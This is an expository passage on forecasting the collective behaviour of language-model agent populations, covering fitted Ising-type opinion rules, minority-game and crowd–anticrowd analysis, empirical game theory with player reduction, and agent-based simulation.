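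Agents tend to move towards lower energy, but with some randomness. If the other agents' opinions stay fixed, the energy with sᵢ = −1 exceeds the energy with sᵢ = +1 by 2(Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + gᵢ). El and colleagues turn this difference into a probability with the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 0.5 at zero and approaches 0 and 1 at the extremes:

P(sᵢ = +1 in the next round) = σ(β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + gᵢ)

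Here the coupling β measures how strongly one agent's opinion pulls on another's, and gᵢ now includes the scale of the randomness. Physicists know this as the Ising model of a magnet. The majority game's formula is the special case in which every agent has the same positive coupling to every other agent.

The leaning gᵢ comes from the text of the agent's persona and the text of the question. A separate program turns each text into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduce to three. A weighted sum of these numbers and their products gives the leaning, so the rule can estimate it for new questions.

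### Why one coupling became three

Any message tended to draw the agents towards the sender's opinion, and an unfriendly label mostly weakened the pull. A single coupling cannot represent this, because it makes an unfriendly contact push an agent away exactly as hard as a friendly one pulls it closer. El and colleagues therefore used β₀ for the effect of any contact, β⁺ for the extra pull of a friendly one and β⁻ for the push of an unfriendly one. A friendly contact then has a total weight of β⁺ + β₀ and an unfriendly one β₀ − β⁻.

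Suppose an agent leans against a statement, with g = −1.5, and would agree with probability 0.18 if it had no contacts. It has one friendly contact who agrees with the statement and two unfriendly contacts who disagree. In the single-coupling version, let the coupling be 1. In the three-coupling version, let β₀ = β⁺ = 1 and β⁻ = 0.5, so a friendly contact has a weight of 2 and an unfriendly one has a weight of 0.5.

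| Contribution | One coupling | Three couplings |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own leaning | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| One friendly contact who agrees | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Two unfriendly contacts who disagree | −1 × (−2) = 2 | 0.5 × (−2) = −1 |
| Total | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Probability of agreeing | 0.82 | 0.38 |

The fitted weights of friendly contacts ranged from 0.99 to 3.03 across the four models and two kinds of question. The weights of unfriendly contacts ranged from −0.47 to 0.73, and only GPT-4o mini on political statements was clearly pushed away from the views of unfriendly contacts. The researchers rescaled the inputs before fitting, so these values are better for comparing the two kinds of contact than for calculating an agent's probability by hand.

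Weak repulsion helps explain why most communities moved towards agreement, because two opposing camps last only if something keeps them apart. El and colleagues also ran the fitted rule with different amounts of randomness. In every combination of model and question type, the fitted randomness was below the level at which groups lose any stable majority or division. The rule therefore predicts that weakly held opinions will harden over the rounds, as they did in the live communities.

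### How well the rule predicted opinions

Plain accuracy would make a poor forecast look good here, because agents rarely change their minds and often favour one answer. If 90% of opinions stay the same from one round to the next, copying the current opinion is right 90% of the time but predicts no changes. *Physics of Agents* uses balanced accuracy instead. It sorts the observed steps into four groups, by whether the agent switched or stayed and whether it ended at +1 or −1, and averages the accuracy over the groups with equal weight. Copying the current opinion scores 50%, because it is always right when agents stay and always wrong when they switch. Always predicting the same answer also scores 50%.

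A one-step forecast uses the actual opinions in one round to predict those in the next. A rollout starts from the initial opinions alone and feeds each prediction back into the rule for all eight rounds. The table shows the range of balanced accuracy across the four models, in per cent, on new questions and new random networks.

| Method | Political, one step | Political, rollout | Maths, one step | Maths, rollout |
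|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence: opinions never change | 50 | 59–65 | 50 | 53–62 |
| No interaction: leaning only | 46–60 | 46–60 | 45–59 | 45–59 |
| Mean field: leaning and group average | 54–68 | 57–66 | 65–73 | 56–68 |
| One coupling | 52–76 | 48–67 | 50–68 | 48–60 |
| Three couplings | 75–86 | 67–77 | 76–85 | 61–68 |

Persistence can exceed 50% in a rollout because it copies each agent's first opinion, which is right again if the agent later switches back.

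The rule with three couplings was the most accurate for every model, but its advantage over the mean-field baseline shrank in rollouts, where a wrong prediction for one agent becomes a wrong input for all of that agent's contacts in the next round. On maths questions, the advantage in rollouts was 10 points for GPT-4o mini, 3 for Qwen and less than half a point for Gemma and Llama. Knowing the network helped a great deal in predicting the next round, but for Gemma and Llama it hardly helped in predicting the whole course of a maths discussion.

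The choice of measure also matters. Llama agents gave one answer to the political statements so often that always predicting that answer had a plain accuracy of 87%, compared with 81% for the three-coupling rollout. The simpler forecast may do as well for an operator who wants to know how many agents will hold each opinion, but not which ones will switch.

The couplings transferred to other kinds of network. El and colleagues fitted the rule to GPT-4o mini agents on random networks and applied it unchanged to square and triangular grids, where every tie was friendly, and to a family of networks with a more regular pattern of ties. One-step accuracy ranged from 85% to 98% and rollout accuracy from 60% to 89%. The rule beat all the baselines in every case.

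The largest test had 64 agents, half running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both released in 2026. One-step accuracy was 82% on political statements and 80% on maths. In rollouts, the rule scored 70% on political statements, compared with 56% for the mean-field baseline, but on maths it scored 67%, compared with the baseline's 71%. The researchers fitted new couplings to this group, so the test shows that the same kind of rule can describe a mixed group of newer models, but not that old couplings carry over to them. They used only one network and ran each question once.

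Agents in deployment rarely update at the same time. In another test, GPT-4o mini agents updated one at a time at random moments, and the researchers added a fitted update rate to the rule. The rule's rollouts on new networks had a plain accuracy of 78.5% on political statements and 65.9% on maths. Assuming that no agent changed its answer was almost as accurate, at 76.9% and 65.0%.

### When identical communities end differently

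El and colleagues ran every community four times with the same personas, question and network. The four runs often ended differently, so no forecast based on the starting conditions could have been right about every run.

Very small differences between runs can change the outcome. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same coding task, at the temperature setting that should remove randomness. The first 93 tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) were identical. The 94th was "search" in one run and "check" in the other, and the runs ended in opposite outcomes.

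One can estimate this limit by using one run to predict another. In the earlier population, which ends with A in 70% of runs and with B in 30%, two random runs match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A forecaster who always predicts A is right 70% of the time, which is the best anyone can do from the starting conditions alone. *Physics of Agents* treats the match between runs as the ceiling on predictability, which somewhat underestimates the true ceiling.

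For this reason, the researchers judged the rule by how well it predicted the distribution of outcomes. They sorted communities into five types according to whether they began and ended with a clear majority and whether the majority changed sides. They then ran the fitted rule from the real initial opinions, drawing each new opinion at random using the rule's predicted probabilities. The predicted shares of the five types were off by about 3 percentage points on average for maths and 5 for political statements, and never by more than about 10. The rule made individual agents switch back and forth too often, but these errors largely cancelled out in the group totals.

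These shares combine many questions and networks, so the rule could overestimate the chance of a reversal in one community and underestimate it in another. Four repeats are too few to check this, because if an outcome's true probability were 50%, an estimate from four repeats would have a standard error of 25 percentage points.

Some communities were more predictable. On one question, all four runs on a random network kept their initial majority, while all four on a square grid reversed it. A network can therefore affect the outcome of one question consistently even if most outcomes vary between runs.

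### Can pairwise influences simply be added up?

The logistic rule adds the contacts' influences as log-odds, then converts the total into a probability. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of one opinion divided by the probability of the other. Suppose a message from one contact raises an undecided agent's probability of agreeing from 0.50 to 0.73, an increase of 1 in log-odds. If a message from a second contact has the same effect on its own, both together should give log-odds of 2, or a probability of 0.88. An analyst can test this by showing the agent each message alone and then both.

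Influence scores are hard to convert into such weights. A judge that moves from 2 in 10 to 7 in 10 has changed by 2.2 in log-odds. But most of the judges in the pair tests gave the same label in all ten runs, which makes their estimated probability exactly 0 or 1 and their log-odds infinite. Measuring how close to 0 or 1 their probabilities were would require many more runs or the model's own word probabilities.

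There is good evidence that influences are not always additive. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites an experiment on multiple-choice questions in which a single correct ally made most of the models tested more likely to follow a wrong majority. If influences were additive, the ally would have made them less likely to do so. In another experiment it cites, on visual tasks, even a few correct peers reduced conformity.

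How strong a message is may also matter less than whether an agent receives it. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents based on eight models learned of a norm from sources that ranged from a few people mentioning it casually to an order from top management. Average conformity stayed between 80% and 88% and did not rise steadily with the strength of the source. If a casual remark has almost the full effect, a second message can add little.

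When an agent has many contacts, it also matters whether the agent responds to the sum or the average of their opinions. Suppose an agent has 100 friendly contacts, of whom 55 agree with a statement and 45 disagree. With a coupling of 2 and no leaning of its own, the summed rule gives an input of 2 × 10 = 20, and the agent is almost certain to agree. If the agent responds to the average instead, the input is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and the probability of agreeing is 0.55. The degree-dependent responses that Baumann and Starnini measured fit neither version exactly. The communities in *Physics of Agents* hardly test the difference because each agent has so few contacts.

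A contact's weight can also depend on what it writes. When El and colleagues fitted separate couplings for right and wrong answers on maths questions, friendly contacts had more influence in all four models when their answer was right. This is consistent with the results of swapping explanations in the pair tests, and it helps to explain why communities corrected a wrong majority more often than they abandoned a right one. But an operator usually doesn't know the right answer in advance, so these couplings are more useful for explaining past discussions than for predicting new ones.

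*BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) gives some support to the assumption that only the latest messages matter. It found that its agents influenced each other only through the current prompt, with no build-up over rounds. Agents with a long memory would need extra terms in the model. The restriction to two opinions is easier to relax, because the Potts model already extends the Ising model to several options. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adapts the Potts model to debates between language models.

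### What data an operator would need

Estimating who influences whom requires at least a log of each agent's opinion before and after each update, and of the opinions it saw in between. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, estimated couplings from such logs for three small open models. Copies of one model were arranged on a square grid, and each agent saw the yes-or-no states of its four neighbours before choosing its own. The fitted log-odds of an agent choosing yes are 2(h + Jk), where h is the model's bias towards yes, J is the coupling (how strongly each neighbour influences the agent), and k is the number of neighbours at yes minus the number at no.

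The bias was much larger than the coupling in all three models. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature, h was about 2.8 and J about 0.35. Even when all four neighbours answer no, the log-odds of yes are 2 × (2.8 − 1.4) = 2.8, a probability of 94%. A grid of these agents soon fills with yes answers, but the agents would have given almost the same answers without seeing one another, so agreement is not evidence of influence. De Nobili also ran every test with the two labels swapped, which shows whether a model favours an opinion or just the word "yes".

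Agreement also makes influence hard to measure. If nearly all of an agent's neighbours always say yes, the log contains almost no examples of how it responds when they say no. De Nobili had this problem with Mistral 7B and had to combine data from nearby temperatures. An operator could avoid it by starting some test runs with mixed opinions.

Estimating influence need not take much data. The main fits in *Physics of Agents* estimated only 19 numbers, using about 164,000 updates for each model on maths questions and half as many on political statements. The 64-agent fits reached similar accuracy with about 10,000 and 5,000 updates. Estimating a separate coupling for each pair would take far more data, since 64 agents form 4,032 speaker-listener pairs. The pair tests suggest a compromise of giving each type of listener its own susceptibility and assuming that speakers are alike until the data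 show otherwise.

Logs from a working deployment have a further weakness, because agents may be in contact for reasons related to their opinions. Achitouv, Chavalarias and Lahoche (2026), in *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model*, fitted a similar rule to a year of climate debate among 165,400 Twitter accounts. Accounts with many connections changed sides less often, but the researchers note that connections may make users stubborn or stubborn users may attract connections. The researchers also inferred both opinions and ties from who retweeted whom, so connected accounts would tend to appear to share opinions even without influencing each other.

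El and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the ties themselves. They propose changing ties, messages or initial opinions to test whether the couplings predict the effect. An operator can run a small version of this test by giving an agent the same inbox with and without a particular message, and repeating both versions until the difference is clear.

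## Replacing many agents by a few groups

When there are too many pairs of agents to estimate each influence separately, an analyst can work with groups instead, provided the agents behave in only a few distinct ways. One method sorts agents that act alike into blocs and uses the sizes of the blocs to calculate how much total demand fluctuates. Another, from game theory, keeps the agents' available strategies but replaces a 100-player game with a four-player one. A later section covers the groups that financial market researchers use, such as classes of trading accounts.

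### The El Farol problem and the minority game

The economist Brian Arthur posed the El Farol problem in 1994 and named it after a bar in Santa Fe. As *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes it, a fixed number of people decide independently each week whether to go to the bar. Going is worthwhile only if attendance stays below some threshold. The customers can't coordinate in advance, so each has to predict attendance from past weeks. No prediction they all share can be right, because they would all go if they expected a quiet evening and all stay home if they expected a crowd.

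In 1997 the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified this into the minority game. An odd number of agents each pick one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. The agents see only which side won in the last few rounds. If they see two rounds, there are four possible histories. A strategy lists one action for each history, so there are 2⁴ = 16 strategies. Each agent receives a few of these at random and always plays whichever would have done best so far. If 101 agents share 16 strategies, many must play the same one in each round.

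Such problems are hard for language models too. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed 20 agents around a simulated bar with a 60% crowding threshold. The agents showed a preference for going to the bar without being instructed to, and they did not fully solve the problem.

### Crowds and anticrowds

Crowd–anticrowd theory explains how much attendance fluctuates in these games. In *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, the agents using one strategy form a crowd, and those using the exact opposite strategy form its anticrowd. Let each agent's action count as +1 or −1, with both equally likely over time. A crowd of n agents then adds +n or −n to the total, which has a variance of n². An anticrowd of k agents always moves the other way, so the pair together adds +(n − k) or −(n − k). If the pairs are unrelated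 to one another, their variances add up:

variance of the total = Σ (n − k)²

The table applies this to seven agents.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| All seven independent | 7 × 1² | 7 |
| All seven together | 7² | 49 |
| Six together and one alone | 6² + 1² | 37 |
| Two unrelated blocs of three, and one alone | 3² + 3² + 1² | 19 |
| Two opposed blocs of three, and one alone | (3 − 3)² + 1² | 1 |

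Splitting a herd of seven into unrelated blocs of three, three and one reduces the variance from 49 to 19, so the typical fluctuation falls from 7 to about 4.4. If the two larger blocs always oppose each other, the variance is only 1. An analyst therefore has to know both how big the blocs are and how they move relative to one another.

The theory explains why fluctuations in simulations of the minority game first shrink and then grow as the agents' memory gets longer. With a short memory there are few strategies, so large crowds form without anticrowds of similar size. With a very long memory, hardly any two agents share a strategy, and they behave like independent coin tosses. At intermediate memory lengths, crowds and anticrowds are similar in size and largely cancel out, as *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market* explains. *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Market Games*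 reports very good agreement between the theory and simulations. However, the simulated agents followed fixed tables, so the researchers could count each crowd exactly.

Language-model agents are rarely perfectly correlated, so their blocs add less to the variance than blocs of identical agents would. By the earlier formula for correlated agents, a bloc of three with a pairwise correlation of 0.25 contributes 4.5, compared with 9 if the correlation were perfect.

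### Seven small models sharing one resource

Johnson, one of the physicists who developed this theory, later applied it to language models in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026). Seven agents competed for a resource that could serve C of them at once, with C ranging from 1 to 6. The experiment was meant to represent devices such as electric cars that share charging points without a central coordinator. The agents ran on six models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with one model used twice. The largest had 410 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as Llama 3.1 8B.

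Each round, a model reads how many agents tried to use the resource in recent rounds, in a form such as "3,1,2,4,", and assigns probabilities to the next number. A separate program adds up the probabilities of 0 to C attempts, which gives the model's forecast P that there will be enough room. Each agent also has a disposition p between 0 and 1, and tries to use the resource with probability

p × P + (1 − p) × (1 − P)

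If P = 0.8, a follower with p = 1 tries with probability 0.8 and an anti-follower with p = 0 tries with probability 0.2. An agent with p = 0.5 tries with probability 0.5, whatever its model predicts. If at most C agents try, those who try score +1 and those who don't score −1. If more than C try, the resource is overloaded and the scores are reversed.

Johnson compared five set-ups of increasing sophistication.

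| Set-up | How agents decide | Dispositions adapt to results | Agents form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned coins | Each tries with probability C/7 | No | No |
| Identical learners | Copies of one model | Yes | No |
| Mixed models | Six models, all followers | No | No |
| Mixed learners | Six models | Yes | No |
| Grouped learners | Six models | Yes | Yes |

In the last set-up, agents gain loyalty to a group that does well. If an agent's loyalty falls too low, it defects to whichever other group is closest to its own disposition. Within about 50 rounds, the seven agents usually split into three followers, three anti-followers and one agent in between. The agents' dispositions mattered more than their model family, since one OPT model joined the two Pythia models instead of the other OPT model.

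When the resource was scarce (C below 4), the tuned coins overloaded it least often and the identical learners most often. Both set-ups of mixed learners also overloaded it often, though at C = 2 grouping reduced the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points. When the resource was plentiful, the mixed and grouped learners overloaded it least, and almost never once C exceeded 60% of the number of agents. In this case, grouping made overload slightly more frequent.

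The order reversed at a capacity of about half the number of agents (C/N ≈ 0.5), and it reversed there again with 11 and 15 agents. With 15 agents, grouping lowered the overload rate by 11.9 points at C/N = 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at C/N = 0.67. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give all the cars the same cheap software, but with five stations it should invest in varied models that learn.

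### How much the groups explain

Johnson explains the benefit of grouping under scarcity by the variance of demand, calculated as the sum of the squared bloc sizes. Blocs of three, three and one limit this variance to 19, compared with 49 if all seven agents formed a single bloc. This explanation is incomplete because less variable demand reduces overload only if demand is usually below capacity. At C = 1, the grouped learners overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, so demand was usually above capacity. Steadier demand around the same average would have caused more overloads. An analyst therefore needs to know the average demand as well as the bloc sizes to forecast overload.

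A simple calculation shows that a crossover near one half can arise without groups or language models. The table gives overload rates for seven independent coins whose chance of heads either matches the capacity or is always one half.

| Capacity C | Coins with probability C/7 | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |

The fair coins do worse than the tuned coins under scarcity and better under abundance because their average demand stays at 3.5. In Johnson's grouped set-up, the number of attempts also stayed around three or four when capacity was plentiful, so part of the set-up's low overload rate came from leaving capacity unused.

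The tuned coins also had an unfair advantage, because setting their probability to C/7 requires knowing both the capacity and the number of agents, which the language-model agents did not know. Cars running identical cheap software would match the coins' performance only if the software had this information and each car chose randomly and independently.

The results may also not apply widely, for three reasons. The models are very small, although Johnson considers this realistic for devices that run without a network connection. An outside program imposed the grouping rule, so the experiment does not show that agents would form such groups by themselves. The agents could only try or hold back, whereas real devices could also wait in a queue, ask for less or negotiate.

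*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) provides some evidence from larger models, using a similar game with four agents and a capacity of two. Large models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for agents choosing by coin flip. But the runs differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how the researchers added randomness, so model size may not be the cause.

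### A forecast from two blocs

In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) used blocs to make a numerical forecast for more recent models. They had 11 agents play the minority game, some running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They wanted to know how many agents could use the stronger model before it stopped giving them an advantage.

The forecast needs only two measurements. In groups of weaker agents alone, each agent chose the side that the group favoured after a given history with probability 0.539, barely above chance. A single stronger agent chose its own favoured side with probability 0.737. The forecast assumes that the stronger agent favours the side the weaker agents avoid.

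With actions counted as +1 and −1, a weaker agent pushes the total towards the crowd's side by 2 × 0.539 − 1 = 0.078 on average, and a stronger agent pushes it the other way by 2 × 0.737 − 1 = 0.474. If f is the share of stronger agents, the two pushes balance when

0.078 × (1 − f) = 0.474 × f

This gives f = 0.14, or between one and two of the 11 agents. Above that share, the side the stronger agents prefer is usually the majority, so they lose. The measured share was 0.13, but the forecast had a wide 95% range, 0.07 to 0.25, because the data were so limited.

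The researchers also calculated how much more a stronger agent would earn per round than a weaker one, when a win pays +1 and a loss −1. They considered both stronger agents that all follow the same rule and stronger agents that split between the sides as well as possible.

| Stronger agents | Measured advantage | Forecast if they all follow one rule | Forecast if they divide themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
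| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The measurements clearly favour the single shared rule, although each comes from only two or three runs. They are weaker evidence that the stronger agents recognised what the crowd was doing. A bloc of six that ignored the crowd would have had a disadvantage of 0.28, almost the same as the forecast, because six of 11 agents acting together form the majority whichever side they choose.

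The model was less accurate for 11 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It predicted a variance 3.25 times that of independent coin flips, but the measured ratio was 2.59. The behaviour of a bloc can therefore change with its size.

### Choosing the groups

Grouping agents by the company that made their model is unreliable. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models in five games. In the game of chicken, where two players each decide whether to dare or yield, the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. Telling models apart took about 150 runs per pairing, so a few tests may not show which models belong in the same group.

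Grouping by personality is only somewhat better. Mori and Johnson gave agents descriptions such as "optimist" or "risk-averse", then sorted 154 agents into three clusters by their behaviour. Agents in the three clusters tried to use the resource in 85%, 59% and 20% of rounds on average. About 73% of the optimists were in the most demanding cluster, so grouping by description alone would have misplaced the other 27%. Mori and Johnson did not test whether the clusters predicted anything beyond the data used to form them.

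Correlations can also mislead, because they show only whether agents depart from their usual behaviour at the same time. In one test, three optimists shared a resource that could serve only one of them. Their diversity score, based on correlations, was 2.98 out of a possible 3, yet they overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds because each nearly always tried to use it. An analyst should therefore compare how often agents act as well as whether they act together, then check the groups on rounds that were not used to form them.

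Sometimes the groups follow from who makes the decisions. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) studies populations in which a few language models advise all the players, and treats the models as the players. One example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If two models advise everyone and one of them advises a large enough share of the population, that model always does worse in equilibrium than its smaller rival.

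### Estimating a game by simulation

The methods so far take the agents' behaviour as given. But operators can replace a model or rewrite a prompt if another choice would serve them better, and the best choice depends on what other operators choose. Predicting which choices will last is a problem for game theory.

A strategy is a complete rule for how to act, and a profile is a list of each player's strategy. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. The regret of a profile is the most that any single player could gain by such a switch, so it is zero in an equilibrium. Game theorists usually calculate equilibria and regret from a formula for the payoffs, but nobody has such a formula for a marketplace of language-model agents.

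Empirical game-theoretic analysis estimates the payoffs by simulation. In Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of the field, the procedure has four main steps:

1. Choose a short list of strategies, such as five combinations of model and prompt.
2. Simulate profiles of these strategies many times and average each player's payoff.
3. Find the equilibria of the estimated game.
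4. Look for new strategies that would do better against those equilibria, add them to the list and repeat.

In an example from the survey, three bidders compete for three items, one after another. Each bidder offers 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item would add to the value of its collection. If all three offer 30%, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who switches to 50% earns 44.2, and one who switches to 70% earns 28.9, so all three offering 30% is an equilibrium.

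If all three offer 50%, each earns 36.8, and a bidder who switches alone to 30% earns only 36.9. The profile is not an equilibrium, but its regret is 0.1, so bidders would have little reason to leave it. An operator predicting what agents will do should therefore consider low-regret profiles as well as exact equilibria.

### Letting four players stand for a hundred

The main obstacle is the number of profiles. If all players have the same options and payoffs, only the number of players using each strategy matters. For N players and S strategies, the number of different profiles is the number of ways to choose N items from N + S − 1. With three players and three strategies this is 10, but with 100 players and five strategies it is 4,598,126. At one minute per profile, simulating each once would take almost nine years.

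Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, replace the full game with one that has fewer players. An older method treats each player in the small game as a coalition. If four players stand for 100 agents, each controls 25 agents that always switch strategies together. This can give the wrong equilibrium. Suppose agents can build links to one another, and a link raises its builder's payoff only if many others also build them. No agent gains by building links alone, so building none is an equilibrium. A coalition of 25 could gain by building many links at once, so the coalition method would miss this equilibrium.

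In deviation-preserving reduction, each player in the small game controls only one agent and sees the other players as representing everyone else. With four players standing for 100 agents, the three opponents represent the other 99, or 33 each. Suppose two players in the small game use strategy A, one uses B and one uses C. The payoffs come from three simulations of the full population:

| Payoff needed | Agents using A | Agents using B | Agents using C |
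|---|---|---|---|
| For a player using A | 1 + 33 = 34 | 33 | 33 |
| For the player using B | 66 | 1 | 33 |
| For the player using C | 66 | 33 | 1 |

There are 35 ways to assign five strategies to three opponents, and the player can use any of the five, so the reduced game needs 5 × 35 = 175 profiles. Simulating them all once, at one minute each, takes about three hours. Every simulation still contains all 100 agents, so the saving comes from running fewer combinations.

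Wiedenbeck and Wellman proved that if all the players use the same single strategy, the profile is an equilibrium of the small game exactly when it is one of the full game. This holds because the payoffs being compared are the same in both games, those of one agent that switches strategies while all the others keep theirs. There is no such guarantee for equilibria in which agents use a mixture of strategies.

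### How large the errors were

Wiedenbeck and Wellman measured these errors in games small enough to solve in full, with 12 players and six strategies. Each full game had 6,188 profiles, while a four-player reduction needed 336. They tested 250 examples of each of three kinds of game. In congestion games, an option's payoff falls as more players choose it. In local-effect games, the payoff also depends on how many choose related options. In credit-network games, players decide whom to lend to, and a simulation determines the payoffs.

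The table compares the equilibria of four-player reductions with those of the full games. The distance between two equilibria is 0 if they assign the same probability to every strategy, and about 1.41 if each puts all its probability on a different strategy.

| Game | Distance, coalition method | Distance, deviation-preserving | Strategies wrongly included or left out, coalition method | Strategies wrongly included or left out, deviation-preserving |
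|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 0.117 | 0.022 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| Local effect | 0.117 | 0.037 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Credit network | 0.860 | 0.640 | 3.72 | 1.60 |

The deviation-preserving method worked well in the first two kinds of game but not in the third, where it got more than one of the six strategies wrong on average. With six players in the reduced game, the coalition method came closer to the credit-network equilibria.

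The deviation-preserving method did better when judged by regret, including in credit networks. For every coalition reduction, some deviation-preserving reduction needed fewer simulations and gave equilibria with lower regret in the full game. Low regret means that agents would have little reason to change strategy. The forecast of how many agents use each strategy can still be wrong, because quite different mixtures of strategies may give almost equal payoffs.

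We have less evidence about large populations because the full games are too big to solve. Wellman and colleagues cite a study by Brinkman that represented financial markets of up to 216 agents with four or six players and found that the reduction added little regret compared with the markets' normal variability. They also warn that the error can be arbitrarily large in the worst case. *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* (2023) likewise describes the method as relying on the hope that results from the small game will roughly hold in the large one.

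Other methods keep the full number of players. In *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games* (2019), Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck trained neural networks to estimate what an agent would earn by switching strategy. The training used simulations of a tiny fraction of the possible strategy profiles.

### Use with language models

No published study appears to have applied deviation-preserving reduction to a population of language-model agents, though some have used related methods. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), models are told to be either collective or selfish and write their strategies as computer code. The researchers then simulate users who copy the combinations of model and attitude that earn more, to find which mixtures the population tends towards. The code does not change during a game, so developers can inspect it and reject dangerous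 strategies before deployment.

Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, used language models to help build games about farmers in the Amu Darya basin in Central Asia. They split the problem into two-player games between neighbours over water and a larger game about fishing. Different ways of simulating the farmers produced very different collective behaviour, even with the same model of the river, crops and fish. Changing the payoffs influenced the simulated farmers more effectively than prompting them to be rational or altruistic.

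An equilibrium predicts a population's behaviour only if something moves the population towards it. Operators could do this by repeatedly replacing low-scoring strategies, but agents with fixed models and prompts may not move towards it. In the minority game, for example, six copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro kept losing to the weaker agents because they made the same choices as each other. For a fixed population, the measured behaviour of its blocs is a better basis for prediction than the strategies that would score highest.

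### When grouping fails

Groups can change during a run. If the two blocs of three in Johnson's experiment started moving together, the variance would rise from 19 to 37, even if each agent acted as often as before. Changing the prompt can also alter a group's behaviour. When Chong and colleagues gave every agent a private random number that it could use to vary its choices, the predictability of the single stronger agent fell from 0.737 to 0.652, and the weaker agents changed too. To check whether the blocs are stable, one can estimate them from the first half of a run and use them to predict the variance in the second half.

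A rare type of agent can have a disproportionate effect on the outcome. In a group of seven, if two blocs of three always oppose each other, the seventh agent decides the majority in every round. Leaving that agent out because it is only one of seven would make the outcome impossible to predict.

Player reduction has a similar weakness. In the example with 100 agents, each player sees 0, 33, 66 or 99 others using a given strategy. Suppose a shared service fails once ten agents use an aggressive strategy. The simulations would show that one such agent is harmless and that 33 are not, but not that the limit is ten. An analyst who suspects such a limit can simulate the numbers in between. The method treats agents as interchangeable only if they have the same options and payoffs, so a coordinator needs its own role in the game, which Wiedenbeck and Wellman allow for.

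The analysis can miss strategies that nobody listed. In the auction example, offering 30% is the best of the three listed choices, but the simulations cannot show whether offering 20% would pay more. The problem is worse with language-model agents, which can invent tactics during a run, such as asking a competitor to stay away. An analyst can ask several models for strategies that beat the predicted equilibrium, then simulate their suggestions and add any that succeed to the list. If new suggestions keep succeeding, the list is still too short to support a forecast.

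## Agent-based simulation

An agent-based model gives each agent rules and simulates the agents' interactions to produce the collective outcome. Every agent can have its own contacts, memory and goals, which a mean-field equation or a reduced game usually has to simplify. But each run shows only one possible outcome, so an analyst has to run the model many times. The analyst also has to choose the model's parameters from data and check that it predicts something beyond those data.

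### Building a model

Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, give the general form. Each agent i has a state sᵢ, such as whether it uses a certain tool. At each step, a rule f determines its next state:

sᵢ(t + 1) = f(sᵢ(t), messages from its contacts, e(t), θ)

Here e(t) is the environment, such as a price or a shared file, and θ stands for the model's parameters. A second rule updates the environment, and the analyst adds up the agents' states to get the totals of interest.

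Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents use a new tool. In each round, every non-user looks at one random agent and, if that agent uses the tool, adopts it with probability c. With c = 1, about 90 of the 900 non-users adopt it in the first round. Over three rounds, the average number of users rises from 100 to 190, then 344, then 570.

These figures depend on the schedule, the order in which agents act. They assume that all agents decide at the same moment. If the agents act one after another in random order, those late in a round can copy those who adopted the tool earlier in it, and the total after three rounds rises from 570 to about 843. The figures also depend on the interaction structure. This example is well mixed, but a modeller could instead give each agent a fixed list of contacts.

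Because the choices are random, the modeller repeats the run and records the average and spread of the results. With 500 runs, the standard error of the average is about 1/22 of the spread between runs. Estimating rare outcomes can take far more runs, as a later section explains.

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs affect the result most. With c = 0.8, the example gives 449 users after three rounds. Raising c by 5% increases this to 473, while starting with 5% more users increases it to 466, so an error in c affects the result slightly more. Changing one input at a time can miss effects that occur only when several inputs change together, so modellers also vary several at once.

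### Different rules with the same totals

A model can match the observed totals with the wrong rules. Suppose the agents in the example ignore one another, and each adopts the tool when its own work first requires it. If 90 agents reach that point in round 1, 154 in round 2, 226 in round 3 and so on, the totals are the same as under the copying rule with c = 1. But the two rules give very different forecasts if the operator removes the first 100 users at the start.

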